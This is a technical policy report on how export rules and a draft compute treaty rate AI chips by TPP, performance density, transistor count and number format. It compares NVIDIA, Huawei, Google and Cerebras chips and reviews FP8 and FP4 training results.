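
The speed usually quoted for Google's sixth-generation TPU, Trillium (TPU v6e), is 918 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, which gives 14,688 TPP. For its successor, Ironwood, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists 42.5 exaflops (42,500 PFLOP/s) for 9,216 chips, or 4,612 TFLOP/s per chip, but doesn't state the number format. Each chip could therefore have a TPP of 18,400 if the format is FP4, 36,900 if it is FP8 or 73,800 if it is FP16.

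Ironwood's performance figure is very likely an FP8 rating. Google Cloud says that the eighth-generation TPU 8t "introduces" native FP4, which rules out FP4 for Ironwood. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* treats the Ironwood figure as comparable with an FP8 rating for a newer chip. If the figure were a 16-bit rating, Google would have left a faster 8-bit speed out of its own marketing.

Google's advertised performance multiples can't replace processing rates. Google advertises Ironwood as having four times Trillium's performance per chip, but Ironwood has 2.5 times Trillium's TPP and 5 times its quoted speed. Google also claims "nearly 3x" the compute per pod (a group of linked chips) for the TPU 8t over Ironwood. Tom's Hardware gives the 8t 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4, so a pod of 9,600 reaches 121 exaflops, 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5. But this ratio compares a 4-bit total with what is almost certainly an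 8-bit one. The 8t pod has only 1.4 times the TPP of the Ironwood pod.

The 8t's rating of 50,400 TPP is fairly certain. Google says native FP4 doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units, so FP8 should run at about 6.3 PFLOP/s, and both formats give the same TPP.

The TPU 8i, Google's chip for running finished models, is the hardest TPU to rate. Tom's Hardware reports 10.1 PFLOP/s in FP4, or 40,400 TPP. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaflops in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips. That is also 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip, but in FP8 it gives 80,800 TPP. One source may have the wrong format, or the 8i may run both formats at the same speed, in which case the higher rating applies. Across one pod, the two ratings differ by the equivalent of about 2,900 H100s.

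### Cerebras

Cerebras's current wafer, the WSE-3, is usually quoted at 125 PFLOP/s of "AI performance", with no number format attached. If that figure is for FP16, the wafer's TPP is 2,000,000, equal to 126 H100s, and half as much if it is for FP8. Cerebras also designs its processors to skip multiplications by zero, so the wafer's speed on dense calculations could be much lower than the quoted figure.

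A single wafer stays within the draft treaty's limit of 253,440 TPP only if its dense FP16 speed is at most 15.84 PFLOP/s, about an eighth of the advertised figure.

### The ratings side by side

| Chip | Peak rate, TFLOP/s | Format that sets TPP | TPP | H100-equivalents | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | FP16 990; FP8 1,980 | Either | 990 × 16 = 15,840 | 1.0 | NVIDIA's published speeds |
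| NVIDIA H200 | As H100 | Either | 15,840 | 1.0 | Institute for Progress, 2025 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 16-bit, about 2,340 | FP16 | 2,340 × 16 ≈ 37,500 | 2.4 | Derived from SemiAnalysis |
| NVIDIA B300 | FP4, about 14,060 | FP4 | 14,060 × 4 ≈ 56,200 | 3.6 | Derived from Institute for Progress, 2025, and SemiAnalysis |
| NVIDIA Rubin R200 | FP4 35,000 | FP4 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 8.8 | Tom's Hardware |
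| AMD MI300X | FP16 1,307 | FP16 | 1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918 | 1.3 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B | FP16 280–400 | FP16 | × 16 = 4,480–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 | CSET |
| Ascend 910C | FP16 750–781; INT8 about 1,500 | FP16 | × 16 = 12,000–12,500 | 0.76–0.79 | Zuo and colleagues, 2025; SemiAnalysis |
| Ascend 950DT, Atlas 950 | FP16 486; FP8 919; FP4 1,783 | FP16 | 485.9 × 16 = 7,775 | 0.49 | Huawei, undated |
| Ascend 950DT, Atlas 650E | FP16 425; FP8 804; FP4 1,560 | FP16 | 425 × 16 = 6,800 | 0.43 | Huawei, undated |
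| Ascend 950DT, top version | FP16 547; FP8 1,034; FP4 2,007 | FP16 | 547 × 16 = 8,752 | 0.55 | Lockwood, 2026 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | BF16 918 | BF16 | 918 × 16 = 14,688 | 0.93 | Commonly quoted figure |
| TPU Ironwood | 4,612, probably FP8 | FP8 | 4,612 × 8 ≈ 36,900 | 2.3 | Google Cloud, undated |
| TPU 8t | FP4 12,600 | FP4 or FP8 | 12,600 × 4 = 50,400 | 3.2 | Tom's Hardware |
| TPU 8i | 10,100, FP4 or FP8 | Unclear | × 4 or × 8 = 40,400 or 80,800 | 2.6 or 5.1 | Tom's Hardware; heise online |
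| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000, format unstated | Unclear | × 8 or × 16 = 1,000,000 or 2,000,000 | 63 or 126 | Commonly quoted figure |

### What counts as one chip

Every rating above is for one chip, but makers disagree on what counts as one chip. Manufacturing equipment limits the size of a single die. Epoch AI explains that designers now fit more computing power into one product by wiring together several dies side by side in a package. Blackwell joins two large logic dies this way, and NVIDIA sells the pair as one GPU.

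NVIDIA put two dies in one product before Blackwell. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite boards such as the K80, from the early 2010s, whose two dies communicated through a comparatively slow switch. Blackwell's dies have a purpose-built connection. The difference between two chips on a board and one chip made of two dies is therefore the speed of the connection, which the TPP formula does not include.

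An inspector could miscount Huawei's 910C chips by a factor of two. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* documentation, written for people who schedule jobs on the machine, describes a node as eight modules with two "Ascend AI Processors" each, or 16 processors in total. In its sales material, Huawei counts each module as one 910C. A system sold as 384 chips would therefore appear in the scheduling software as 768 processors.

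This probably also explains a disagreement over the chip's speed. CSET reported that Huawei had cut the 910C from 50 cores to 24, the same number as a 910B, which would put it at about 6,000 TPP. But 24 could well be the core count of just one of its two dies. With CSET's formula and a clock of 1.8 GHz, two 24-core dies reach 752 TFLOP/s and two 25-core dies reach 783, close to the two estimates in the table.

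Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to Lockwood. If each held the full 384 chips, they add up to about 290,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who took the chip count from the sales material and the speed from a document about single dies would record half that.

Company comparisons contain the same confusion. In Huawei's keynote, Xu claimed that the planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would have 56.8 times as many processors as NVIDIA's NVL144 system, which implies that the NVIDIA system has 144 GPUs. But the 144 in NVIDIA's name counts dies, which sit in 72 packages. Each of Huawei's 8,192 chips also contains two AI dies, so the ratio is 114 when packages are counted for both systems.

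Xu also claimed that the Huawei system would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVIDIA system, which allows a rough check on Rubin. If he was comparing FP8 speeds, the NVIDIA system's speed would be 8 exaflops divided by 6.7, or 1.19 exaflops. Across 72 packages, that is 16.6 PFLOP/s each, or about 133,000 TPP, within 6 per cent of the figure in the table. Across 144 dies, it is half as much per die. This doesn't show whether the rate is dense, since both figures presumably come from NVIDIA.

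Total TPP is the same whether chips are measured by die or by package, as long as the count and the rating use the same unit. The choice does matter for limits on single chips. A Blackwell package, at 37,500 TPP, is far above the US ceiling of 21,000 for sales to China, but each of its dies, packaged and sold separately, would rate about 18,750 and pass that part of the test.

The BIS formula treats a wafer-scale processor as one integrated circuit with one very high rating, but in practice it competes with whole servers. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras's machine as a "system", the same class as NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. It lists most NVIDIA and Huawei products as "cards" and Google's data-centre TPUs as "chips".

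TPP handles wafer-scale chips better than a device count would. It adds up processing units regardless of how they are divided among chips, so cutting a wafer into 60 chips would leave the total unchanged, even though the chips would lose the wafer's fast internal links.

### Which comparisons hold at peak

TPP fairly compares the peak performance of the H100, H200 and MI300X. All three are on open sale, and their ratings use the dense 16-bit speeds that their makers publish. TPP compares the 910C with them almost as reliably, because three separate ways of working out its speed agree within about 4 per cent. It also compares a 910B or 950DT well with an H100 once the exact model is known, apart from the about 12 per cent that depends on whether vector units are counted.

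Ironwood and the first Blackwell have almost the same TPP, at 36,900 and 37,500. The comparison is fair if Ironwood's figure is in FP8, as it almost certainly is. The TPU 8t and the B300 are harder to compare because their ranking depends on the number format. The B300 leads by about 12 per cent if FP4 is counted, but the 8t leads by about a third if only FP8 is counted.

The remaining doubts are larger:

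| Chip | Lowest TPP | Highest TPP | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 6,800 | 8,752 | The exact version |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 37,500 | 56,200 | The exact version, and its speed in each format |
| TPU 8i | 40,400 | 80,800 | The FP8 speed |
| NVIDIA Rubin R200 | 70,000 | 140,000 | Whether the rate is dense |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1,000,000 or less | 2,000,000 | The format, and whether the rate is dense |

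Under the draft treaty's limit, an owner could keep 16 H100s without monitoring, or 12 MI300Xs, 20 or 21 Ascend 910Cs, or 32 of the 950DTs in Huawei's Atlas 950. The limit for the TPU 8i would be six or three chips, depending on which news report gives the right number format. A company with 100,000 TPU 8is would own either 255,000 or 510,000 H100-equivalents.

Most of this uncertainty comes from missing documentation, not from the formula. Google or Cerebras could remove it by publishing one line with the dense speed of a single package in each number format. The US requirement to declare TPP doesn't cover chips that Google keeps in its own American data centres or that Huawei sells in China.

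## What does performance density add, and does it work for wafer-scale and multi-die chips?

A limit on the speed of a single chip doesn't stop customers from buying many small data-centre chips that together would match a restricted one. To prevent this, in October 2023 BIS added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres (mm²). Performance density replaced the 2022 threshold on data exchange between chips, which NVIDIA had avoided by selling near-identical chips with slower links.

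Performance density helps prevent developers from splitting a chip to get under a TPP threshold, because dividing a chip doesn't change its TPP per unit of die area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 on a die of 814 mm², or 19.5 TPP per mm². If NVIDIA sold the same design as four quarter-size chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.5.

For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows. The letters refer to the paragraphs of entry 3A090.

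| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | a | a | a | a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Not covered | b | b | a |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | b | a |
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Exporters of data-centre chips under paragraph b can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), but data-centre chips under paragraph a don't qualify. To ship to China under NAC, exporters notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

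BIS doesn't derive the figure of 5.92 in its explanation of the thresholds, but a chip with that density reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 811 mm², almost the size of the H100's die. A chip that large therefore meets both of paragraph a's tests at the same TPP, while a smaller one meets the density test first.

### Which silicon counts

The formula uses only part of the package's area. According to the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), this area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which have a channel that stands up from the surface of the silicon. Chipmakers adopted these transistors at roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation. HBM stacks don't count, although they take up much of the package.

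Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters calculating performance density must count the area of the whole logic die, including its SRAM, the fast on-chip memory used as cache. For a package made of several small dies, or chiplets, they add up the areas of the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leave out the planar ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) also has a section on the calculation.

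Leaving planar dies out of the area stops designers from lowering a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die from an old factory. But TPP covers every processing unit on the chip, including any on planar dies, so a chip made only of planar dies has a TPP but an area of zero. Its density is undefined, and only the 4,800 TPP threshold can cover it.

### Densities of the four families

NVIDIA and Cerebras publish their die areas, Google gave an upper limit for its older TPU v4, and the usual figure for Huawei's dies is an analysts' estimate.

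| Chip | TPP | Logic die area, mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,000–12,500 | About 1,330 (estimate, two dies) | 9.0–9.4 |
| Ascend 910B, slowest | 4,480 | About 665 (estimate) | 6.7 |
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | Under 600 | Above 7.3 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1,000,000–2,000,000, if the advertised rate is dense | 46,225 | 22–43 |

Much of the gap between the H100 and the 910C comes from manufacturing. Huawei's 7-nanometre-class process fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre than NVIDIA's 5-nanometre-class one. Huawei partly compensates by using more silicon, so the 910C reaches about three-quarters of the H100's TPP with 1.6 times the area.

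Disabled silicon also lowers performance density, because it still counts as area. The H100's die has 576 matrix units, of which NVIDIA enables 528, partly so that it can sell dies with a few defects. The four 910B models show a larger effect. Assuming they all use the same die, their densities range from 6.7 to 9.6, depending only on how many cores Huawei enables and how fast it runs them.

The TPU v4 is also made on a 7-nanometre process, and on-chip memory takes up a large part of its die. Google hasn't published die areas for its newer TPUs, but the maximum printable die size puts a lower limit on their performance density. Standard equipment can't print a die larger than about 858 mm², so if Trillium has a single logic die, its density is at least 17.

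The WSE-3's density figure looks too high. If the advertised 125 PFLOP/s is a dense FP16 rate, the chip has twice the H100's density. That would be surprising, because Cerebras uses a similar 5-nanometre process and fills much of the wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The mismatch is some evidence that the advertised rate assumes skipped zeros or a shorter number format. If the dense FP16 rate were an eighth of the advertised one, the density would be 5.4, below that of the slowest 910B.

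Density changes the legal result for only two chips in the table, the slowest 910B and the TPU v4. Both have a TPP below 4,800 and fall under paragraph a because of their density. The H100, the 910C and the WSE-3 fall under it on TPP alone.

### Several dies, or one enormous one

When a package's dies are identical, its performance density is the same whether an inspector measures one die or the whole package. A single 910C die has about 6,000 TPP on 665 mm², a density of about 9, and the pair has twice as much of both. Density avoids the confusion over what counts as one chip, provided that the TPP and the area are for the same number of dies. An inspector who divided the TPP of the package by the area of one die would get about 18 and wrongly conclude that Huawei had nearly caught up with the H100.

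Performance density is harder to apply to packages with different kinds of dies. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four larger ones that handle cache and connections. By published estimates, the compute dies total about 920 mm² and the lower dies about 1,480 mm². The lower dies also have non-planar transistors and probably should count as logic, which would give the chip a density of 8.7. Counting only the compute dies gives 22.7. The classification therefore determines whether the MI300X's density is similar to a 910C's or higher than an H100's.

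Cache raises a similar problem. SRAM on a logic die counts toward a chip's area, but the definition seems to allow the argument that a separate SRAM-only die is memory and doesn't count. Moving cache from the logic die to a separate one could then raise the chip's density without making it faster.

The formula applies to a wafer, which is one very large logic die. But density is TPP per unit of die area, so a wafer and a chip the size of a fingernail can have the same density. If the WSE-3's advertised rate were in dense FP8, its density would be 22, close to the H100's, although it has 57 times the area and 63 times the TPP.

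### Lowering the score

A designer can lower a chip's density by slowing the chip or by adding silicon. NVIDIA seems to have slowed the H20, which it designed mainly for export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best NVIDIA GPU sold in the United States, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the best one exportable under the 2025 rules, and 3.54 times that of the H200. These ratios put the H20 at about 2,370 TPP, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. It therefore falls outside both paragraphs, with about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

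Del Sozzo and colleagues list the H20, L20 and L2 as the most powerful NVIDIA GPUs exportable under those rules. They estimate that, until Washington approved sales of the H200, the 2025 controls limited exports to a performance level NVIDIA had passed in 2020.

A performance density limit makes it expensive to replace powerful chips with many weaker ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 needs a 750 mm² die to get below a density of 3.2, so matching 16 H100s would take 106 of these chips and six times as much silicon in total. Under a TPP threshold alone, the buyer could use small, dense chips and pay for almost no extra silicon. The added expense may be enough to deter a commercial buyer, but a government with spare factory capacity might accept it.

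Chip companies have objected to the use of performance density itself. In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (January 2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to open the NAC exception to all data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800. BIS had already exempted chips below that level if they weren't meant for data centres, and the association argued that this showed BIS considered them less powerful. The association saw no security-based or other logical reason why a density of 5.92 or more should make a difference.

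That argument considers chips individually, but BIS was worried about buyers who combine them. BIS gave this reason in the 2023 rule, and its February 2025 text still excluded dense data-centre chips from the exception. In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), submitted in April, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS hadn't addressed some of the association's earlier comments. It also repeated its request for an exemption for mass-market chips, which shops sell from stock and customers install themselves.

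Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that, under BIS guidance, exporters using the exception should submit a chip's TPP and performance density, along with a datasheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how it is marketed.

### Does a treaty need it?

Density can't be part of a treaty's total. Two H100s have twice the TPP of one but the same density, so adding their densities to get 39 would be meaningless. Dividing a country's total TPP by its total die area would give an average that shows how modern its chips are, but not how much computing they can do. The protection that density gives is also less necessary in a treaty that adds up TPP, because small chips count towards the total anyway.

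Performance density could still help decide which chips states must declare. The draft treaty leaves its definition of an AI chip to a future annex. Copying the American table into that annex would be a mistake, because it would leave out chips like the H20. A state with 100,000 H20s would then hold about 15,000 H100-equivalents outside the register.

A plain floor of 1,600 TPP would cover the H20, the slowest 910B and the TPU v4 without any measurement of area. Density would then only be useful for excluding hardware that few people would call an accelerator. If a large server processor with some matrix circuits reached 2,000 TPP on 1,600 mm² of silicon, its density of 1.25 would mark it as a general-purpose chip, and states wouldn't have to declare every ordinary server. Density wouldn't exclude gaming cards, though. The RTX 4090 scores about 8.7, about the same as a 910C, which is why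 BIS has to look at marketing instead.

Even a plain floor would leave a gap, since 159 chips of 1,599 TPP together exceed the draft's cluster limit. The floor could determine which chip models need their own entry in a register, but an inspector checking a cluster would have to count the smaller chips too.

US rules contain another possible test, based on transistors. Under the February 2025 text, when a chip factory or an outside packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre chip under paragraph a. An approved designer can rebut this with a statement of the chip's TPP and density. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packager can certify that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. (The November 2026 rule has since changed the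 notes on who may certify chips.)

The company can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. Adding silicon therefore moves a chip closer to the limit, even though it lowers the chip's performance density. The H100, with about 80 billion transistors, and the H20, which uses the same silicon, are both far over the limit. The count covers the whole package, so a customer can't stay under the limit by ordering small dies from a factory and having another company join them.

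The transistor test also has gaps. The TPU v4 has 22 billion transistors by Google's count and would pass, despite a TPP of 4,400. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the factory process the wafer evenly, and to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It also objected that a packaging company can't certify a finished package before it has received the dies.

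Density may be most useful to a treaty as a check on declarations. TPP depends on what the maker claims, but an inspector can open a sample package and measure the dies. If a state declared a new chip with 1,330 mm² of 7-nanometre logic at 3,000 TPP, its density would be 2.3, about a quarter of the 910C's. The low density might have an innocent explanation, such as a large cache or many disabled cores, or the state might have understated the chip's speed. Inspectors would have reason to test that chip first and to check whether the owner could switch any disabled cores back on.

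## How should low-precision arithmetic and skipped zeros be counted?

AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and then 8, and some now train large models mostly in 4 bits. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so it counts two 8-bit operations the same as one 16-bit operation. The draft treaty uses this conversion for chips but a different one for training runs, and recent experiments mostly support the latter.

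### What the bits hold

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some bits for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest for the mantissa, which holds its digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, which Google adopted for its TPUs, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, so it covers a much wider range of sizes with fewer digits. NVIDIA and Huawei chose FP16 for their early AI chips, according to *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024), a paper on Huawei's formats. Both formats count as 16 bits in TPP.

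FP8 has two common versions. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. E5M2 has a wider range but less precision. Developers often use E4M3 for the weights and E5M2 for the gradients, which training uses to update the weights. Huawei's HiFloat8 varies the split between exponent and mantissa bits, giving more mantissa bits to numbers near 1 and fewer to very large or very small ones.

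An FP4 number has only 16 possible bit patterns. In the usual version, E2M1, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Almost no real weight equals one of these values, so 4-bit formats group numbers into blocks and store a scale factor for each block. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers and then uses the scale factors to rescale the result.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.060. NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, maps it to 6, its largest 4-bit value, so the scale factor is 0.01. A weight of 0.012 becomes 1.2, which rounds to 1 and comes back as 0.010. A weight of 0.002 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number can therefore cause smaller numbers in its block to round to zero, and smaller blocks reduce how many are affected.

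MXFP is an open standard, supported by several chipmakers, in which 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers with a more precise 8-bit scale, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole table of weights. Huawei's HiFloat4 (HiF4) uses blocks of 64 numbers with three layers of scaling. The whole block shares one factor, and within it each group of eight and each group of four shares one extra exponent bit.

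| Format | Numbers per block | Shared scale data, bits | Bits per number, with its share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8 | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 | 4.5 |
| HiF4 | 64 | 32 | 4.5 |

### When speed doesn't follow bit length

TPP stays the same across formats only if speed is inversely proportional to bit length. If halving the bit length multiplies speed by k, TPP changes by a factor of k/2. On the H100, speed doubles from FP16 to FP8, so TPP is 15,840 in both formats.

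NVIDIA's newer chips break the pattern in both directions. An NVIDIA team gives the relative speeds of two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the later GB300, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Abecassis, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying each speed by the bit length shows what TPP makes of them:

| Format | Bits | GB200 speed, BF16 = 1 | Speed × bits | GB300 speed, BF16 = 1 | Speed × bits |
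|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| MXFP6 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| MXFP4 or NVFP4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 24 |

The GB300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8 (k = 3), so FP4 sets the rating of its B300 chips. MXFP6 runs no faster than MXFP8 on either product, so its score is a quarter lower. This does not affect the rating, because the US rule uses the format with the highest score.

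That clause can mislead when a chip lacks a format. By TPP, Huawei's Ascend 910C appears 60 per cent stronger than the newer 950DT in the Atlas 950, but the 910C does not support FP8. A developer who trains in FP8 gets 919 TFLOP/s from the 950DT but would have to use 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C, at about 781 TFLOP/s, which makes the newer chip 18 per cent faster. The 910C can process 8-bit integers at about 1,500 TFLOP/s, and researchers have trained models with integers, so a skilled team might recover some of the difference.

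A missing format can also make a chip's rating too high. A chip that did only 4-bit arithmetic, at 4,000 TFLOP/s, would have a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100. But no published recipe could train a large model on such chips alone, because every recipe does part of the work in longer formats.

### The bit length of a block format

An NVFP4 number takes 4 bits, or 4.5 with its share of the scale factor. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's technical notes, the bit length of a multiplication is that of its longer input, but the notes don't mention shared scale factors.

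On the natural reading, NVFP4 counts as 4-bit arithmetic, because its scale factors never enter the individual multiply-accumulates. Abecassis and colleagues describe how Blackwell's matrix units multiply the 4-bit numbers within a block, add up the products, apply the scale factors to that partial sum, and accumulate the results in a longer format.

Using 4.5 bits would raise the B300's TPP from about 56,200 to 63,300, a difference of 0.4 H100s per chip. It wouldn't change the 950DT's rating, which comes from FP16. The scale factor is also an 8-bit input to a multiplication, but that multiplication happens once per block and isn't the operation the notes define, so it doesn't justify a higher figure.

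HiF4 is harder to count. Huawei's paper *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra exponent bits amount to shifting a number left or right. If a chip makes that shift before the multiplication, the multiplier's physical input may be wider than 4 bits. Huawei could declare 4 bits while an inspector reading the circuit design argued for 5 or 6, which would raise the rating in that format by 25 or 50 per cent. A treaty could avoid the dispute by counting only the bits stored for each individual number and ignoring shared scales.

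### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Researchers compare formats by training the same model on the same data in each format and measuring the loss, which is the error in the model's predictions. A gap of 1 per cent means that the low-precision model's final loss was 1 per cent higher than the reference model's.

FP8 training is now routine. DeepSeek reported a gap of less than 0.25 per cent between FP8 and BF16 when developing the method for its V3 model. Abecassis and colleagues describe FP8 as widely adopted and use an FP8 model as the reference in their main test of FP4.

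In that test they trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The gap stayed below 1 per cent for most of the run and ended slightly above 1.5 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58 per cent and the FP8 model 62.62. The NVFP4 model averaged 56.67 on coding tests against 59.52 for the FP8 model, a difference the team suspects is noise. Its averages in mathematics and in languages other than English were slightly higher than the FP8 model's.

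The block format matters as well as the number of bits. Abecassis and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats that Blackwell supports. NVFP4 finished about 1.5 per cent behind BF16, and MXFP4 about 2.5 per cent behind. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4, though both formats have the same peak speed and TPP.

Other teams have since narrowed the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models with 340 million to 7 billion weights, includes a method that cut the gap from 0.94 to 0.59 per cent. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several earlier recipes. They tested an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

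The largest test of FP4 is NVIDIA's own. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens. Training a full copy in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA's engineers took saved versions of the model from three points in the run, continued each for 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the losses. They differed by less than 0.4 per cent on average. This probably understates the harm from FP4, because each BF16 continuation started from weights already trained in FP4. Training became unstable late in the run, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, so the number format was probably not the cause.

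| Test | Weights | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | About 1.5% at the end | FP8 |
| Abecassis and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4; MXFP4 | 1.5%; 2.5% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.81% | BF16 |
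| Taghian and colleagues | 8 billion | 50 billion | HiF4; NVFP4; MXFP4 | 0.85%; 0.99%; 1.44% | BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.4% on average | Short BF16 continuations |

Huawei's results are useful for a treaty because they show Chinese engineers working on the same problem with their own format. The margin between HiF4 and NVFP4 is too small to separate from chance, as the team acknowledges. Their stronger claim is that HiF4 trains stably with less extra processing. HiF4 reached a gap of 1.55 per cent on a model of 1 billion weights with no stabilising techniques, while NVFP4 failed to train without its 32-bit scale. But the team ran every linear layer (a layer that multiplies by a table of weights) except the first and last in 4 bits, which is a harsher test than NVIDIA recommends for its own format. They also simulated the 4-bit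 arithmetic in BF16 on older Ascend 910B chips, so they measured quality but not speed. They wrote that no Ascend chip yet supported HiF4 or MXFP4 directly, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's listing of an MXFP4 speed for the 950DT.

NVIDIA's 4-bit recipes all keep roughly 15 per cent of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network. Agrusa and colleagues found that their model of 8 billion weights became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can mislead. Huawei's tests stopped at 50 billion tokens.

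The part left in BF16 takes up a large share of the time. If 15 per cent of operations run at BF16 speed and the rest run four times as fast, as on a GB200, the whole job runs 2.8 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16. On a GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast, the gain is 3.4 times. FP8 gives about 2 times on either product. These are upper limits based on peak speeds. Abecassis and colleagues studied accuracy and didn't report how much time FP4 saved in practice.

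### Is a shorter operation worth less?

For training, an 8-bit operation is worth almost as much as a 16-bit one. In each experimental comparison, the FP8 and 16-bit versions of the model process the same tokens, so they perform almost the same number of operations, and the FP8 version ends up nearly as good. If an 8-bit operation were worth only half as much, a developer using FP8 would need twice as many operations to get an equally good model.

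A 4-bit operation is worth somewhat less than a BF16 one. MXFP4 trailed NVFP4 by one percentage point and needed 36 per cent more tokens to catch up. If the remaining 1.5 points between NVFP4 and BF16 took tokens at the same rate to close, an NVFP4 run would need about 60 per cent more to match BF16. An NVFP4 operation would then be worth about 0.6 of a BF16 one, whereas TPP gives a 4-bit operation a weight of 0.25. This is a rough extrapolation from one fairly small model, and the newer recipes would give a higher value than 0.6.

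Results are similar for running a finished model. NVIDIA compared the 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of a model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Both solved 52.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The 4-bit version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Most other differences were around a point or less.

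The weighting also fails for long formats. In TPP, an FP64 operation counts as much as four FP16 operations, but training a language model in FP64 would give almost no benefit over BF16.

Bit length is a better guide to the load on a chip's circuits and memory, so TPP is a reasonable measure of how much data those circuits can process each second. That suits an export rule, which has to rate chips without knowing what buyers will run on them. But TPP is a poor measure of how much training a chip can do when chips support different formats. With the 15 per cent recipe, a B300 could do about 4.7 times as many training operations per second as an H100, which would have to run the 4-bit layers in FP8, but the B300's TPP rating is 3.6 times the H100's.

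### Two units in one treaty

For training runs, the draft treaty counts either FP16-equivalent operations or total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. It doesn't specify how to convert to FP16. If the conversion follows bit length, as in TPP, an FP8 operation is half an FP16-equivalent, so the raw count is higher and the operation counts as one. An FP32 operation counts as two.

| Format | Weight in TPP, FP16 = 1 | Weight in the draft's training limits |
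|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 | 2 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| FP4 | 0.25 | 1 |

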